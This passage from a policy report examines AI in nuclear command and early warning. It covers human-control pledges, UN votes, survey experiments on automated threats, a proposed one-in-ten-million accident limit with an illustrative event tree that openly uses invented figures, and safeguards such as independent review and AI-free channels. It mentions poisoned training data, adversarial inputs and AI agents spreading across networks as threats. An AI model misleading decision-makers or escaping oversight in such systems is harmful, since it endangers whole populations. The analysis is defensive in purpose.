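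Sunlight, the moon and falling rocket parts have all caused false alarms, and better software could remove such false missile tracks before they alarm anyone. It could also detect a real launch that older software would miss. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a missed attack makes a rival's first strike more likely to succeed. But nobody has published a comparison of old and new warning software on the same sensor data. A government could make one for false alarms by running both on its archived data.

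Proposals for detecting faulty sensors have better support. Equipment breaks in peacetime, so engineers have real examples, and they can disconnect or damage a test sensor to see whether the software detects the fault. Such monitoring could have been useful during the alarms of June 1980, but they support the case for automatic checking more than for machine learning, because a simple comparison of messages would have caught that fault.

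Many officials hope above all that AI will give leaders more time. Most of the time it could still save is time people spend conferring, checking the data and briefing the president. AI cannot lengthen a missile's flight or enable a radar to detect missiles over the horizon, and the software that calculates trajectories is already fast. If AI shortens the checks, the president may gain three minutes to think but receive a less reliable warning.

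Participants in Washington worried that AI could also shorten the time for decisions, because rapid analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster and speed up the whole conflict. They noted that governments have other ways to create decision time, some of them possibly safer. For example, a state could make its missiles harder to destroy, so that its leader would not have to launch them before they were hit. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it, and reports that the United States had no agreed method for making that comparison.

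Saltini found that both American and French official documents support using AI for network defence. The case for this use is plausible because networks produce data every day and red teams can test whether the software detects them. But a defensive program would need wide access to the network, which would make it a valuable target. It could also mistake an unusual but valid message, such as a launch order, for an attack and block it.

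None of these benefits requires AI to advise a leader on whether to attack. Engineers can also measure in peacetime how well AI monitors sensors and defends networks. Claims that AI will clarify a crisis or predict an enemy's intentions are supported by much less evidence, since there are few past cases to test them on.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Four of the five recognised nuclear powers have promised that people will control decisions on nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint document submitted during the NPT review process in 2022 (Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). The Chinese and American leaders reached a similar understanding in Lima in November 2024. Russia has made no comparable explicit promise, although Saltini found general agreement in the Russian debate that humans should always play a central role.

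China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom describe their policy as human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" could also cover early warning and intelligence. But nobody has defined "involvement", and an officer who forwards an AI summary without checking it is arguably involved.

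American law has a similar gap. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from commanders, and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions. These safeguards concern either the weapons themselves or what happens after a leader has decided. The provision does not specifically mention the accuracy of the warning that led to the decision.

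The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the broadest text. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any part that contains AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies to that effect and to rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions the danger that AI could mislead decision-makers through malfunction, intrusion or false output.

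The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, adds that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. Such resolutions do not bind states, so this one does little to constrain the countries whose systems it concerns.

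American support for UN action on military AI has also weakened. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, only Russia and North Korea opposed a more general resolution in committee in 2024. A year later the committee approved a successor resolution by 166 votes to 5, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States was among the opponents.

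Diplomacy in 2026 has produced little more specific. The NPT's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda for the autumn. On 19 October, India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India joins the other nuclear-armed states that accept this principle, but in its narrower form.

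A state could keep a promise that only a human will order a nuclear launch and still start a nuclear war by mistake, because poisoned data could mislead the president who gives the order. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

The promises help rule out automatic launch, which is more than a hypothetical danger. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to transfer launch authority if its leaders were dead, and two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own automated response system. But outsiders have no simple way to verify that a state is keeping its promise, and the state could change its software overnight.

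### Why a state might automate its threats

A government might deliberately give up human control to make its threats more believable. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicide. If a computer would carry out the threat, the leader's fear of retaliation matters less. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such a commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing away the steering wheel.

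Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible to British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version Vladimir Putin controls the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. In the first experiment, with 800 citizens, those who read the automated version rated nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely. A second public sample, given less dramatic wording, also found the automated threat more credible.

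The 117 MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, perhaps because they were less sure of their estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, without qualification, that automated threats were more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs. Survey answers also differ from decisions in a real crisis. Even so, a leader who believed the effect was real would have a reason to accept the danger of automation, and perhaps to advertise it.

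### A limit of one in ten million

Saltini and Pan argue that nuclear states should replace promises of human control with a commitment to a measurable result. They suggest that these states agree to keep the chance of an accidental launch below one in 10,000,000 per year, whatever mix of people and software they use.

They take the idea from nuclear power regulation. American regulators once mainly prescribed which safety features a reactor must have. A major study in 1975 began to estimate the probability of whole sequences of failures, and regulators expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Regulators sometimes explain the approach with the example of a skydiver's parachute. They would require it to open above 5,000 feet but let the manufacturer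 choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

Analysts estimate the risk with an event tree. They start with something going wrong, such as a program generating false threat data, and estimate the chance that each safeguard in turn will fail to stop it. Multiplying these chances gives the risk from that starting event. Adding the risks from all starting events gives the total, and if it exceeds the limit, designers must remove an AI system or strengthen the safeguards.

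To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose false threat data appear once every ten years and a backup system fails to correct them one time in 100.

| Situation | Officers also miss the error | Leader then launches | Chance of launch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, officers see original data | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Calm, officers see only merged data | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |
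| Year-long crisis, officers see original data | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Year-long crisis, officers see only merged data | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first system's risk is one-tenth of the limit, and the last system's is 500 times the limit. Both have the same AI and backup, so the whole difference comes from how much independent information the officers have and how a leader behaves in a crisis. Analysts could study the officers' information in exercises, but nobody has data on the leader's behavior.

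Saltini and Pan concede that the method is poorly suited to assessing human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and that states may find they cannot estimate the risk with confidence. The historical record does not solve this, because it is consistent with a yearly risk nearly 400,000 times the proposed limit. Adversaries make the risk even harder to estimate, because an attacker can choose to act when the other safeguards are weakest, whereas a reactor's valves fail at a fairly steady rate.

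Saltini and Pan reply that even a failed attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little assurance promises of human control provide. This is a fair argument for doing the analysis but a weaker one for a treaty limit, since a government could choose optimistic figures, announce that it had met the target, and create the same false sense of security that Saltini and Pan criticise.

Event trees may be more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one. In the table, giving officers the original data cuts the risk by a factor of 50 whether the leader's chance of launching is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. A government could therefore choose the safer design without knowing the absolute risk, provided the choice did not change how leaders behaved. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, also calls for such a comparison.

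### Reviews by people with access

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, wants every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine how nuclear and related systems might allow accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier safety reviews may have made: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used.

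Unlike outsiders, a review team with full access could trace a warning back from the president's briefing to the sensors and list every model that had altered it. It could check whether two apparently separate programs share training data, a supplier or a base model. It could also insert false data during an exercise and see who noticed. Because such a review covers people and procedures as well as software, it could find dangers that no wiring diagram shows, such as the bomber that flew near the radar station at Thule.

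Williams points out that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A team would need experts in both fields, all with clearance, and enough independence to report that a favoured programme was unsafe. Sagan's research on the American record suggests that military organisations may resist such findings.

Reviews also go out of date when engineers retrain a model, so major updates should trigger at least a partial repeat. No national review can include a rival's software, but reviewers could still ask which of their own country's automated responses an adversary might mistake for preparations to attack.

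### Keeping parts of the system separate

Players in the European exercises wanted early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data sources. One way to provide this would be to send the original satellite and radar signals to a second group of officers, who would assess them using simple rule-based tools. They would do this before seeing the AI's assessment, because people who have already read a confident answer may look for reasons to agree with it. They would also have to work this way every day, or they would lose the skill.

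A channel without machine learning would still make mistakes, as the false alarms of the Cold War show, but it would be useful because its mistakes would tend to differ from those of a machine-learning channel. An input designed to fool a neural network may not affect a rule based on the strength of a heat signal, and poisoned training data cannot corrupt a program that was never trained. As with two kinds of sensor, commanders would have to decide in advance what to do when the channels disagreed.

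The Washington workshop proposed two other forms of separation: keeping AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority, and isolating networks so that AI agents could not spread from one system to another. Both make unauthorised launch less likely, but a misleading assessment could still reach a leader through the normal chain.

Using several different models is a weaker safeguard than an AI-free channel, since models from different companies often make the same errors. Buyers can make shared failures less likely by checking that the models do not share a base model or training data, and by updating them at different times so that a bad update does not reach all of them at once. Using several models still makes an attack harder, because an adversary has to corrupt several suppliers instead of one.

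Disclosure could help both within and between governments. Within a government, each assessment could include a record of which AI systems contributed to it and where to find the original data. Analysts who saw that two reports relied on the same model would know not to count them as separate evidence. This would address Shanahan's worry about AI summaries entering nuclear assessments unmarked. A leader with ten minutes to decide would not have time to check the record, so analysts would have to use it before the briefing.

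Saltini recommends that the five powers describe how they manage AI risks in their national reports to NPT meetings. This might correct worst-case assumptions, such as a belief that a rival has connected its warning system directly to its missiles. Governments will not want to reveal which software they use, because an attacker could practise on a copy. They could disclose general rules, such as a requirement that people check the original sensor data, but rivals could not verify that the rules were followed.

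The last proposal is that states refrain from attacking each other's nuclear command systems. According to Saltini, China has called on nuclear states not to use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic assets, and Russian doctrine treats an attack on NC3 as possible grounds for nuclear use. The war game about hacked nuclear command offers some experimental support for restraint. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's system chose to launch a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

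An agreement not to target nuclear command would be hard to define and harder to verify. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an enemy in a conventional war would have strong reasons to attack them. An intruder only gathering intelligence may look the same as one preparing sabotage. The agreement also would not prevent accidental damage from a backdoor planted for ordinary espionage.
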